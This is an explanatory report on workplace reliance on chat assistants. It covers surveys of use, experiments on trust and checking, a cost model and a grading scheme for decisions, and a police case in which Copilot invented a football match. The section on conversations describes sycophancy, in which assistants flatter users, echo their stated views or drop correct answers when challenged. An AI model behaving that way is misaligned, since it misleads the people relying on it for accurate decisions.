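# Reliance on chatbots in workplace decisions and the controls that can limit its harm

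## What it means to rely on a chat assistant at work

A chat assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a chatbot built on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate text. Users type questions and read the replies. Employees use assistants to draft documents and look things up, and increasingly to work out what to conclude, recommend or decide. Two organisations shape this use. The developer trains the model behind the assistant, and the deployer, usually the employer, gives the assistant to its staff and sets the rules for its use.

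A purchasing manager, for example, might have to recommend one of two packaging suppliers. She pastes both quotations into the company's assistant and asks for a comparison. The reply covers price, delivery time and contract terms, and recommends supplier B. She asks four follow-up questions: whether B's price holds for smaller orders, what happens if B delivers late, how hard it would be to switch, and whether B is still the better choice. Then she pastes the recommendation and its reasons into a memo to her director. This is an ordinary use of a chat assistant. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), a study of how a reply's length affects people's ability to find errors in it, describes people using general-purpose assistants in their daily work to think through problems, compare options and get a quick first take.

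A manager who pastes a chat assistant's paragraph into a memo has relied on the assistant. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the assistant's output, and a colleague could observe it by comparing the memo with the chat. Trust is an attitude, meaning what she believes or feels about how dependable the assistant is. The two often go together, but either can occur alone. She may think the assistant is poor at reading contracts and paste the paragraph anyway because the memo is due at four. Her deputy may think highly of it but never use it for purchasing because company rules forbid that. A staff survey about trust therefore gives a deployer only a rough idea of how many people act on wrong answers.

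Whether her reliance did any harm depends on whether the recommendation was right. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 research papers, define appropriate reliance as accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. Overreliance is accepting an output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. Four outcomes are possible:

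| | She accepts the recommendation | She rejects the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| **It is right** (B is the better supplier) | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance: she discards good advice |
| **It is wrong** (A is the better supplier) | Overreliance: the memo names the worse supplier | Appropriate reliance: she overrides a bad answer |

The right-hand column shows overrides, in which a user rejects the assistant's answer and gives a different one. An override can introduce an error as easily as it can correct one.

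One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgment. The manager would show this bias if she remembered that B missed two deliveries last year but left this out of the memo because the assistant's comparison looked complete. A single bad decision does not establish automation bias, since she might have weighed everything fairly and still picked the wrong supplier. The bias shows up over many decisions.

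Verification means checking an output against evidence that does not come from the same assistant. Her four follow-up questions may have felt like checking, but they were not verification because the same assistant answered them. Reading the penalty clause herself or calling one of B's customers would have counted.

The table assumes that someone can tell whether the output was right and that it was wholly right or wholly wrong, but neither is reliably true in real work. The assistant's comparison might have the prices correct and the penalty clause backwards, and nobody will know for a year which supplier was the better choice. Passi and colleagues point out that most studies of reliance make the same two assumptions. Their review therefore uses a distinction from the computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld. Under an outcome-graded standard, accepting an answer is appropriate if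 the answer turns out to be right. Under a strategy-graded standard, it is appropriate if the user had good reason to expect the assistant to do better than the user would on that kind of task. In Fok and Weld's example, a person has been right 60% of the time on a task and the AI 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and accepts an AI answer that happens to be one of the rare errors, the decision is inappropriate under the outcome-graded standard but appropriate under the strategy-graded one. Deployers need both standards because they can count errors only where they know the right answers, but they also have to write rules for tasks where nobody knows them yet.

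### Why a wrong answer reads like a right one

A language model writes its answer in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It takes in all the text so far, which here includes the two quotations, the manager's questions and the earlier replies, and computes the probability of each possible next token. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Developers shape these probabilities by training the model first to predict existing text, and then to produce answers that people rate highly or that pass automatic checks. Many assistants now also search the web, read files and write out intermediate reasoning before they reply. This gives the model better material and often improves the answer, but the model still generates the final text token by token.

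A chatbot can write a false claim as fluently as a true one. "Supplier B delivers within 14 days" and "Supplier B delivers within 40 days" are equally good English, and the chatbot can produce either in the same even tone, with equally orderly reasons. It chooses words using probabilities that measure which words are likely to follow, not whether the claim is true, and most users never see these probabilities. The process also involves some chance, so a second manager who asks the same question about the same quotations might get a different answer.

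Passi and colleagues report that users often treat the fluency, length and speed of an output as signs of its accuracy, partly because checking a long and polished text takes effort. This rule of thumb is tolerable with human authors, because a colleague who has not read a contract usually writes vaguely about it, but an assistant can describe a nonexistent clause in detail. An explicit statement of confidence would help only if the assistant were well calibrated, meaning that how sure it says it is closely matches how often it is right.

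### How a conversation differs from a single recommendation

Much of the older research on reliance is about systems that make one recommendation at a time. For example, a program marks a loan application "refuse", and the loan officer agrees or disagrees. The four outcomes fit the loan officer's situation well, but the purchasing manager's less well.

For one thing, her own questions shaped the advice. She asked what would happen if B delivered late. She did not ask whether A would match B's price, so the conversation filled in the picture of B and left A as it stood after the first reply. Follow-up questions can expose a mistake, but they can also introduce one. Passi and colleagues describe models that apologise and abandon a correct answer when the user asks "Are you sure?"; in their illustration, the model moves the Taj Mahal to Australia. The research behind this dates from 2024 or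 earlier, and newer models may well give way less often. The reply to a challenge is still another output of the same model, however, so a manager who gets the same answer twice has not obtained a second opinion. (Whether people grow more or less careful as a conversation goes on is an empirical question for the next section.)

Replies also adapt to the person asking. If the manager mentions that she is leaning towards B, her remark becomes part of the text from which the model generates its answer, whereas the loan program has no field for the answer the officer hopes to get. This can lead to sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In one early experiment that the Microsoft review summarises, more than 90% of a model's answers to philosophical questions matched the views that users had described when introducing themselves. Philosophical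 questions rarely have an agreed answer, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often an assistant would defer to a user's view about a delivery date.

Assistants write in the first person, thank the user and apologise for errors. In Fuqua School of Business' *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?*, Aaron Chatterji, an economist at OpenAI, discussed a 2025 study of ChatGPT use and said people use it "the way they'd turn to a friend, coworker or mentor". People who treat an assistant as a colleague may well extend it the courtesy of not demanding proof of every statement.

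The loan officer also has a moment of decision, when he presses a button, but the manager had no such moment. She may have settled on B when she read the first reply, while she typed the third question, which was already about how to make the switch, or only when she pasted the text. She also took her criteria from the chatbot, along with the conclusion. The first reply compared the suppliers on price, delivery and contract terms, and left out, for example, their financial health. If she had overridden the recommendation and chosen A, her memo would probably still have argued the case on those three criteria. A count of accepted and rejected recommendations does not measure that kind of reliance.

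### How common it is

Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a tracker based on random samples, found in August 2026 that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily. Daily use was 44% in technology and 29% in finance, but 17% or lower in seven of the ten industries.

Other surveys give similar figures. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 55% of workers had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 listed tasks. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* reports that 40.5% of employed respondents used generative AI for work in August 2026, though for only 5.3% of all working hours. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) found that 45% of 20,275 workers used AI for work at least monthly, but its online sample was not random, so it deserves somewhat less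 weight. Much of the difference between these figures probably comes from the questions. For example, the Census Bureau counts voice recognition as AI, while Harvard's tracker covers only generative AI.

In a 2025 Gallup survey, about six in ten employees who used AI at work used chatbots or virtual assistants (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If that proportion still holds, roughly a third of US employees use them at work at least a few times a year.

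How often they consult it about a decision is harder to establish. The most common uses in the Census Bureau survey were searching for information or technical help (37%), writing (32%), generating ideas (32%) and interpreting, translating or summarising information (31%). Making decisions is not among them, although the purchasing manager could truthfully have chosen two or three of those categories. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, a Gallup report from November, Kemp (2026) found that people who use AI often at work believe it has cut the hours they spend searching and writing, but most of them notice no difference in the mental effort their work takes. So most of them do not feel that they have handed over their thinking, though people are not reliable judges of whether they have.

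More direct evidence on decisions comes from companies that sell assistants. In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 105,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot Chat from February 2026. They used a language model to label each user's goal according to the US Labor Department's catalogue of work activities. "Making decisions and solving problems" was among the top goals. Together with "getting information", it made up more than a quarter of user goals, compared with 6% of the work done in the labour market. The 2025 ChatGPT study that Chatterji discussed reports a much higher share, though it does not separate the two categories. It found that 81% of work-related messages involved either obtaining and interpreting information or making decisions and solving problems.

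These figures are probably too high. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed workers for *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* and concluded that measures based on chat logs tend to sort too many conversations into generic activities that span many occupations. "Making decisions and solving problems" is a very generic category. A small academic sample also suggests that people often consult chatbots about decisions, but it covers only personal ones. Of the 121 participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45% asked a chatbot for advice on personal decisions at least a few times a week, and 12% never did. Consulting an assistant about decisions therefore seems common, but nobody has a good estimate of how common it is at work.

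The people who make decisions are among the users. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study of its ChatGPT Enterprise customers, found that managers and directors made up about 24% of weekly users at the average firm six months after adoption, though they sent fewer messages than their junior colleagues. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that more than two thirds of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries regularly used AI, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

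Workers keep most AI outputs with little or no change. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), a survey of 1,106 employed adults, found that respondents used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and heavily reworked or redid 5%. These figures don't show how much of the accepted material was wrong. The amount of editing is also a poor measure of how well an output was checked, because an employee may check a paragraph carefully and change nothing, or rewrite every sentence and keep a false number.

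### Why less use is the wrong target

A high acceptance rate is good if the outputs are good, and on many tasks an assistant's answer is better than what the employee would have produced alone. Suppose an assistant picks the better of two suppliers in 80 out of 100 comparisons, and a manager working alone does so in 60. If she accepts every recommendation, she makes 80 right choices and 20 wrong ones, and each wrong one is a case of overreliance.

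Now suppose a stern warning makes her more suspicious of every recommendation. She rejects a quarter of them but is no better at telling which ones are bad. On average, she rejects 20 good recommendations and 5 bad ones, and makes 65 right choices. Overreliance falls from 20 cases to 15, but her decisions are much worse overall.

If she instead learns to recognise half of the bad recommendations but wrongly rejects 4 good ones, she makes 86 right choices, more than either she or the assistant would make alone. She also still accepts 86 of the 100 recommendations. The gain comes from discrimination, the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones. A control that leads staff to reject more answers therefore helps only if enough of the additional answers they reject are wrong.

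## How reliance changes in the course of a conversation

People often say that users rely more on a chat assistant with each turn, because each good answer makes them a little more willing to accept the next. On this account, a purchasing manager comparing two quotations might check the first reply against them, skim the second reply, and paste the fifth into her memo without reading it.

The claim treats trust, self-efficacy and checking as one thing, although they can change separately. Self-efficacy here means the manager's belief that she could compare the suppliers without help. She could trust the assistant no more at the end of the conversation than at the start and still check less because she is tired. The distinction matters to an employer because the remedies differ. Figures on how often the assistant is wrong might correct misplaced trust, but they will not help a tired manager.

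### Trust and self-efficacy from one turn to the next

The most detailed record of these attitudes comes from *Authorship Drift* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026), an essay-writing experiment with 302 native English speakers, recruited online, who had all used a language model in the past month. Participants had 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay of at least 300 words, and could use OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as they liked in a chat window beside the text editor. Before sending each new message, they had to rate from 1 to 7 how confident they were that they could complete the essay on their own and how much they trusted the model to support them. They had some incentive to write well, because the best tenth of the essays earned double pay.

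On average, trust rose by 0.111 points per turn and self-efficacy fell by 0.115. The average participant took 4.67 turns, so each rating moved by about half a point over a session. Park and colleagues treated changes of less than two points as noise. By that standard, trust stayed level in 76.5% of participants and rose in 15.6%. Self-efficacy stayed level in 56.6% and fell in 27.5%, and in another 10.9% it fell and then recovered.

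The participants whose trust rose had started with an average rating of 4.0, compared with about 6.0 for those whose trust stayed level. The scale partly explains this difference, since it ends at 7 and nobody who starts at 6 can gain two points. Still, the pattern looks more like a minority of sceptics catching up with everyone else than a steady rise in trust among all users.

In this experiment, how much of the model's text participants used was associated with changes in their self-efficacy, but not detectably with growing trust in the model. Participants whose self-efficacy fell handed in essays that shared more wording and ideas with the model's replies than the essays of participants whose self-efficacy held steady. They also asked the model more often to edit the text directly, frequently several times in a row. Participants who lost self-efficacy and regained it asked more often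 for feedback on their own writing than those who only lost it. Participants whose trust rose kept no more of the model's text than those whose trust stayed level.

It is unclear whether handing over the writing lowers a person's confidence or losing confidence leads a person to hand over more of it. Nobody in the experiment wrote without an assistant, so some of the decline in confidence may happen to anyone halfway through a timed essay. The wording of the questions also changed, since the first was about academic writing in general and the later ones were about this essay. About 19% of participants said that the constant rating distracted them or made them more mindful of their choices. Because an essay has no single right answer, the experiment cannot show whether anyone accepted something false.

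### What a record of right and wrong answers does

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people act on bad advice. Participants answered 30 two-option questions with known answers, on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how sure they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, one at a time and for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

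The adviser was usually a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for one of the two options. Over the first four conversations, it argued for the right option every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others received no feedback. The table gives the share who switched answers in the fifth conversation.

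| Experiment and model | Participant's original answer to the fifth question | Feedback | After four right answers | After two right, two wrong | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (GPT-4.5) | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (GPT-4.5) | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (GPT-4.5) | Sure, and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 (GPT-4.5) | Sure, and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
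| 4 (GPT-5) | Sure, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

With feedback, people relied much less on an assistant that had misled them. The assistant's record made no difference when people got no feedback: an assistant that had been wrong all four times persuaded 89% of unsure participants, and one that had been right every time persuaded 90%. Among participants who were sure of a correct answer, the assistant with the bad record persuaded slightly more (48% against 38%), though that gap could easily be chance. Jones and colleagues assigned feedback at random in the third experiment, so the difference it made there was not due to recruiting different kinds of people.

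Reliance was high before the assistant had any record, which suggests that it does not simply build as trust grows. In the fourth experiment, 83% of participants who disagreed with GPT-5 in their first conversation switched to its answer. After four right answers the figure was 90%, but the increase was not statistically significant. A later comparison, which accounted for how often the model argued for the correct answer, found a rise from 74% to 90%, so reliance may have grown somewhat. The declines were clearer. In the first experiment, switching fell from 56% to 35% over the first four conversations with the assistant that was always wrong, and from 77% to 54% with the one that was wrong half the time. In the second experiment, where participants got no feedback, switching showed no systematic change.

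Longer conversations did not produce more reliance either. The number of messages had no relation to switching in two of the experiments, and in another, longer conversations went with slightly less switching. But having a conversation at all did matter. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a single line naming the supposedly correct answer, with no reasons. Of these, 17% gave up their own correct answer, compared with 42% of those who talked it through. A loan officer who sees only "refuse" on his screen may therefore be less likely to give up a correct judgment than a manager who can ask the chatbot why.

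### Feedback helps, up to a point

The 67% in the table measures overreliance, though it is easy to misread as people learning to follow a good adviser. In the third experiment, the assistant's fifth answer was always wrong. The 67% were people who had been sure of a correct answer and dropped it because the assistant, which had just been right four times, contradicted them. This was more common with feedback than without (67% compared with 38%). Feedback had led these participants to believe that the assistant was reliable, which was true only of the first four answers.

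The same could happen with a good assistant at work. If, as before, it picks the better supplier in 80 of 100 comparisons and its mistakes fall at random, the chance that a manager sees four right answers in a row is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. Many managers would therefore get their first bad recommendation right after a run of good ones, when they are in the same state of mind as the 67%.

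Feedback changed people's general willingness to follow the assistant but did little to help them tell right answers from wrong ones. In the first experiment, where everyone received feedback, participants switched in 76% of cases when the assistant argued for the truth and 82% when it did not, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Being sure of one's own answer gave more protection. Across all four experiments, people who were 90% sure were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept the assistant's argument when it was right than when it was wrong. For people who were 50% sure, the difference was about one percentage point. But people tend to consult an assistant when they are unsure. Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. Of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong, though the researchers had picked questions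 that people often get wrong.

Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly on their own, but they were no harder to talk out of a right answer. Those who said they enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. These figures do not support giving the assistant only to experienced staff on the theory that they will spot its mistakes. But the participants were students and members of the public rating their own knowledge, and a buyer with 20 years of contract experience may do better.

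People also did not always act on the mistakes they noticed. In the second experiment, participants without feedback judged that the assistant with the perfect record had made fewer mistakes than the one that was always wrong, yet they followed both equally. In the first, people rated the always-wrong assistant's reliability 2.5 out of 7 on average, but 61% of them still took its advice in the last conversation. A deployer that only surveyed these users would have learned that they thought the assistant was unreliable, but would have missed that most still followed it.

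The assistant in Jones and colleagues' experiments deliberately argued for falsehoods, whereas a workplace assistant usually errs by accident and is right far more often than not. It also disagreed with the participant in every final conversation, when an ordinary assistant might have agreed. The first three experiments used undergraduates at one American university, and none of the four paid participants more for correct answers. These features may well inflate the percentages. They are less likely to explain why the assistant's record mattered only with feedback, since they applied to both groups.

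### Does checking fall as trust rises?

In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 people, most of whom used chatbots daily. About 67% agreed that they double-check information from a chatbot before acting on it, and 37% agreed that they generally trust its answers. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.01, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relation. If growing trust stopped people checking, those who trust most should check least, and the correlation would be negative. Pyae concludes that checking is a routine, like proofreading, which people keep up whether or not they trust the chatbot. One respondent reported usually trusting its replies and always checking them.

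The survey supports a weaker claim than that. It measured each attitude or habit with a single question, and people tend to overstate how conscientious they are. The sample was mostly young students of computing and engineering. The result also depends somewhat on which respondents are included. When Pyae removed five who had given the same answer to every question, the correlation moved to −0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.04. This is still compatible with no relation, but also with a modest tendency for trusting people to check less. The survey does make it unlikely that trust is the main factor in who checks. Because it asked each person only once, it cannot show whether checking fades as a conversation goes on.

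A small study of employees suggests that it does fade, partly because of tiredness. He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, watched 13 staff of an industrial research laboratory use a tool that breaks a question into steps and passes each to a specialised AI program. One question was about the average tuition at five leading universities. The tool's first plan could contain errors, which participants had to repair by editing the steps themselves or describing the change in a chat. Each person worked through eight questions in a sitting of 70 to 171 minutes.

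In a study by He et al., participants checked the intermediate results carefully at first but later accepted outputs that looked plausible. The researchers attribute this decline in checking to fatigue. They report that trust in the tool's AI-assisted edits grew over the same period, and call the combination a "Trust-Fatigue Paradox".

The evidence that trust grew is weak. Before starting, participants rated their trust in the accuracy of information from language models at an average of 3.62 out of 7. The question at the end of the session was whether they had trusted the tool to merge and split steps appropriately. A person can trust a program to rearrange a plan and still doubt its facts, so a higher score on the later question would not show that trust had risen.

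The decline in checking is more informative because these participants were unlikely to stop. They worked in AI research, their initial trust was below the midpoint of the scale, and they rated their habit of verifying at 5.31 out of 7. Even so, 13 people from one company is a very small sample, and everyone grew more tired and more practised at the same time. Some may sensibly have checked less because they had learned which steps tended to go wrong. A researcher could separate fatigue from practice by giving half the participants a long break before the later questions, or by planting errors at known points and counting how many people catch them early and late.

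### What users do in real conversations

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed real conversations rather than laboratory sessions, in which participants know they are being watched. Their data were 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message, drawn from about 98,000 conversations. Some conversations had been shared publicly from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok or Perplexity, and others came from ChatGPT users who had agreed to have their chats collected. In about three quarters of the pairs, the answer made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user's reply engaged with it. In 28.7% of those pairs, the user visibly scrutinised the answer by asking for support ("What is your source?") or disputing it, and in the rest the user carried on without doing either.

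The 28.7% does not measure how often users verified answers, and the true rate could be higher or lower. A user who asks "Are you sure?" counts as scrutinising the answer, even though the same assistant replies. A user who looks the claim up elsewhere, finds that it is right and carries on counts as accepting it. A language model assigned the labels, and a person who reviewed 650 of them agreed with 89% of those for requests for support, 92% of those for disputes and 81% of those for acceptance.

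A user who had questioned one answer was 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next than a user who had accepted it. This gap may suggest that habits build up from turn to turn, but it can also arise when no turn influences the next. Suppose half of all conversations are about debugging code, where users question 50% of answers, and half are about drafting emails, where they question 10%. Suppose also that, within each conversation, whether a user questions an answer doesn't depend on how they responded to earlier ones. When all the conversations are pooled, users question 43% of the answers that follow a questioned one, but only 24% of those that follow an accepted one. This 19-point gap exists only because a questioned answer is more likely to come from a debugging conversation.

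Biswas and Lin removed this effect by comparing turns only with other turns in the same conversation, which changed the estimate from 25.5 points to −2.9. This method tends to give estimates that are too low when conversations are short, so they also looked at longer ones. The estimate was near zero for conversations with at least five relevant exchanges and 3.9 points for those with at least ten. A further correction for short conversations gave the highest estimate, 7.6 points, which is still far below 25.5. That figure is unstable because the correction splits each conversation in half.

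Since every relevant reply either questions the answer or accepts it, the same numbers also measure acceptance. After accounting for differences between conversations, a user who has just accepted one answer is only slightly more likely, if at all, to accept the next. This counts somewhat against the idea that each acceptance makes another more likely. It does not rule out a slow decline in care of the kind He and colleagues observed, because a user could become less careful over an hour without any single turn affecting the next.

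How often users questioned answers varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned about 71% of answers or more. Such conversations made up 14.0% of those that began with a request for technical help, 12.4% of those that began with a search for information, and only 5.2% of those that began with a writing task. One plausible reason is that users notice broken code when they run it but may miss a wrong date in a well-written paragraph.

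Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (February 2026) found that users of its assistant, Claude, questioned it less when it produced a finished document and more when they went back and forth to improve the result. This does not prove that going back and forth makes people careful, because careful people may do more of it, and a user who has spotted one mistake has a reason to continue the conversation and look for others. The finding about finished documents is more worrying for employers, because an employee may send a memo that looks complete without checking it.

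Biswas and Lin could classify an answer only if the user replied to it, so the last answer in every conversation is missing from their data. For the purchasing manager, that answer is the recommendation she copied into the memo. The log would look the same whether or not she compared it with the contract first.

### From short sessions to decisions at work

Jones and colleagues gave their participants immediate, indisputable feedback, which is rare at work. The purchasing manager will wait a year to learn how supplier B performs. If deliveries are late, the cause may be a strike, a change in her own company's orders or a bad recommendation, and she will probably not remember how much of the reasoning came from the assistant. The experiments without feedback are closer to decisions like hers, and they give little reason to hope that experience alone will teach staff when to rely on the assistant.

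In other jobs, people quickly find out when they are wrong, because a spreadsheet formula fails to reconcile or a lawyer rejects a clause. People in these jobs should be better at judging when to rely on a chatbot, but this is an inference from laboratory results, and no study here has tested it on employees.

The largest unknown is how reliance changes over time. Each participant in the essay experiment wrote one essay, and those in the advice experiments had five short conversations in one sitting. An employee may have hundreds of conversations over a year, and the developer may replace the model during that time. Assistants can also behave differently as a single chat grows long, which matters for how a deployer configures them. Higher stakes could increase or reduce reliance. A manager who must defend her choice to a director has more reason to check the chatbot's advice than a student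 with nothing to lose, but she also has a deadline and other work to finish. A study that could settle the matter would follow the same employees for months, include some decisions with known right answers, and record the phone calls and document searches that never appear in a chat log.

In the meantime, a deployer can supply some of the missing feedback. If the legal department corrects the assistant's reading of a penalty clause, the deployer could tell the purchasing team that same week. The 67% result suggests reporting accuracy separately for each type of task. "It got prices right every time and misread two of the six penalty clauses" gives the manager a reason to check the contract, while "The assistant was right in nine of ten cases last month" invites people to accept the next answer, whatever it is about.

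## Deciding which workplace decisions the assistant may inform

A deployer that records the assistant's accuracy for each type of task can also set rules for each type. A single rule such as "always check the output" applies equally to ordering slides and interpreting a penalty clause in a contract. Staff who find the rule silly for slides may then ignore it for contracts.

The rules should apply to narrowly described decisions. "Purchasing" is too broad to grade, but "choose a supplier for a one-year contract that we can cancel at a month's notice" is narrow enough. Some decisions also need to be split into parts. The purchasing manager's recommendation depends on two prices, a penalty clause and a judgment about which of these matters most. She can check the prices and the clause in minutes but has nothing to check the judgment against.

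### Five questions and three grades

The people who make a decision can grade it by answering five questions:

1. Can someone check the answer before the company acts on it? Verification against a signed contract, for example, counts if it takes less work than making the decision from scratch.
2. What does an error cost, and who pays? Small errors can add up, because one assistant serves the whole company. Ten buyers might misread a standard clause in ten different ways, but an assistant may repeat the same misreading in every contract that contains it.
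3. Can the company reverse the decision? It can reorder the wrong paper, but it can't unsend a letter to a regulator.
4. Does feedback arrive in time? In the advice experiments by Jones and colleagues, people grew warier of a misleading assistant only if they learned the right answers. A team that waits a year for results may repeat a mistake 200 times first.
5. Would the user know the answer unaided? A manager can find out by giving staff some past cases to decide without the assistant. Asking them how expert they are is less useful, since self-rated experts in the same experiments were as easy to mislead as anyone else.

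Staff can use the assistant freely for a decision if an error would do little harm, could be reversed and would soon be noticed, either by the user or through quick feedback. In these cases, they take the same care as with their own work.

Using the assistant with checks suits decisions where an error would be serious or hard to reverse but someone can check the answer first. It also suits decisions where minor errors could accumulate unnoticed. The rule should name the check and the person who does it. "The buyer reads the penalty clause in the signed contract" is more usable than "review the output", which leaves staff to guess what counts as a review. If feedback is slow, someone should check every case, not just a sample. If the user wouldn't know the answer unaided, the check needs a source document or a colleague who knows the answer.

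The strictest grade bars staff from using the assistant to help them decide. It covers serious decisions that nobody can check in advance. Staff may still use the assistant to find documents, or to draft a letter once they have decided.

| Decision | Can someone check first? | Cost of an error | Reversible? | Feedback | Would the user know? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of points in an internal presentation | Yes | Trivial | Yes | Same day | Yes | Free use |
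| Formula for a monthly total | Yes, by adding up a few rows | Low | Yes | Same day | Often not | Free use |
| Whether a contract allows a late-delivery penalty | Yes, in the contract | Thousands of pounds | Partly | Weeks | Often not | Use with checks |
| Supplier for a one-year contract with a break clause | Mostly | Thousands of pounds | Yes | Months | Usually | Use with checks |
| Exclusive supplier for five years | Only the facts behind it | Possibly millions | No | Years | Partly | No use for the decision itself |
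| Whether to dismiss an employee | Only the facts behind it | A livelihood, perhaps a lawsuit | Rarely | Months, if ever | Partly | No use for the decision itself |

This procedure rests on reasoning and has not been tested, and a company may reasonably draw the lines elsewhere. Some laws classify certain decisions, such as hiring, as high-risk regardless of how a company answers these questions. The strictest grade is hard to enforce because a manager who never asks for a recommendation can still be swayed by a summary that, for example, leaves out a supplier's financial health. For these decisions, she should read the source documents herself.

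Questions of strategy often fail the first test because there is no right answer to check against. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, described a study led by Esade Business School that put two-option dilemmas to seven models in 15,000 simulations. One dilemma was whether a firm should use technology to automate jobs or to help the people doing them. The models usually favoured the same fashionable option whatever the details of the company, and often did so even when the researchers reworded the question or asked for pros and cons. A manager therefore can't assume that tailored-sounding advice is based on her company's circumstances, though the advice may still be good, since one option may be better for most companies.

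### When better accuracy costs more

An invented example shows why accuracy alone can't settle the grade. Suppose an accounts team settles 1,000 disputed invoices a year. In each dispute, the contract either allows the supplier's charge or doesn't, so the team must pay or refuse. Without an assistant, the staff get 80% of these decisions right. With one, their final accuracy is

p × a + (1 − p) × r

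where p is the assistant's accuracy, a is the share of right advice that staff accept, and r is the share of wrong advice that they reject. The formula works only for decisions with two options, where rejecting the wrong one means choosing the right one. A buyer with five suppliers to choose from could reject a bad recommendation and pick another bad supplier.

Let p be 0.90, a 0.95 and r 0.30. Final accuracy is then 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 88.5%. Suppose an ordinary mistake costs £1,000 to correct, but accepting a wrong answer from the assistant costs £4,000. The second costs more because the letter to the supplier then quotes contract terms that don't exist, and the dispute goes to lawyers.

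| Assistant's advice | What staff do | Decisions | Outcome | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accept it | 855 | Right | £0 |
| Right | Reject it | 45 | Wrong | £45,000 |
| Wrong | Accept it | 70 | Wrong | £280,000 |
| Wrong | Reject it | 30 | Right | £0 |
| **Total** | | **1,000** | **885 right** | **£325,000** |

Staff working alone would make 200 mistakes a year at £1,000 each, costing the company £200,000. With the assistant, they make 85 fewer mistakes, but the yearly cost rises to £325,000. If they accepted every answer the assistant gave, their accuracy would rise to 90%, but the yearly cost would rise to £400,000.

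To break even, staff would have to reject about 61% of the wrong answers, roughly twice as many as they do now. They would then accept about 39 wrong answers, costing £155,000, and the 45 mistaken rejections would bring the total to £200,000. If staff also accepted only 90% of right answers instead of 95%, they would have to reject 72.5% of wrong answers to break even.

The result depends heavily on the assumed £4,000 cost of an accepted error. If that cost were less than about £2,200, the assistant would save money even at r = 0.30. The example also leaves out staff time, and an assistant that saved more than £125 of it per dispute would pay for itself despite the extra losses. A deployer can usually estimate these costs from its own accounts, but it needs to test the assistant with its own staff to estimate a and r.

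Assessing each type of decision separately can change where the assistant should be used. Suppose half the disputes are about prices, where the assistant is right 98% of the time, and half are about penalty clauses, where it is right 82% of the time. Its average accuracy is still 90%. If staff are equally accurate on both and respond to the advice in the same way, errors made with the assistant cost £52,500 on prices and £272,500 on penalty clauses. Staff alone would lose £100,000 on each. Using the assistant only for prices would therefore cut the total to £152,500, compared with £325,000 if it were used for everything and £200,000 if it were not used at all.

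Checking its answers can also make the assistant worthwhile. Suppose someone compares the assistant's answer with the contract in each of the 1,000 disputes, at £50 per check, and this raises r to 80% without leading staff to reject more right answers. The total cost would be £175,000, including £50,000 for the checks.

### Three failures on the public record

Three organisations have had to explain publicly how a chatbot's output ended up in an important decision or document. Their cases are not representative, since companies rarely publish the mistakes they catch in time, but the official records show in unusual detail which checks were missing.

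In October 2025, West Midlands Police advised Birmingham's safety advisory group, a council panel, on an Aston Villa match against the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. On 16 October the panel recommended giving Maccabi's fans no tickets. For a meeting eight days later, the force gave the panel a written report describing a 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place. A member of the force told the chief inspector of constabulary that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot (Cooke, 2026, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*). The chief constable had told MPs that the force did not use AI, but later confirmed in writing that Copilot was the source.

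The invented match appeared after the original recommendation, so it cannot have caused it, but other AI output may have contributed. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs, a police letter of 10 October, six days before the recommendation, contained questionable material about disorder in Amsterdam, some of which came from an AI search.

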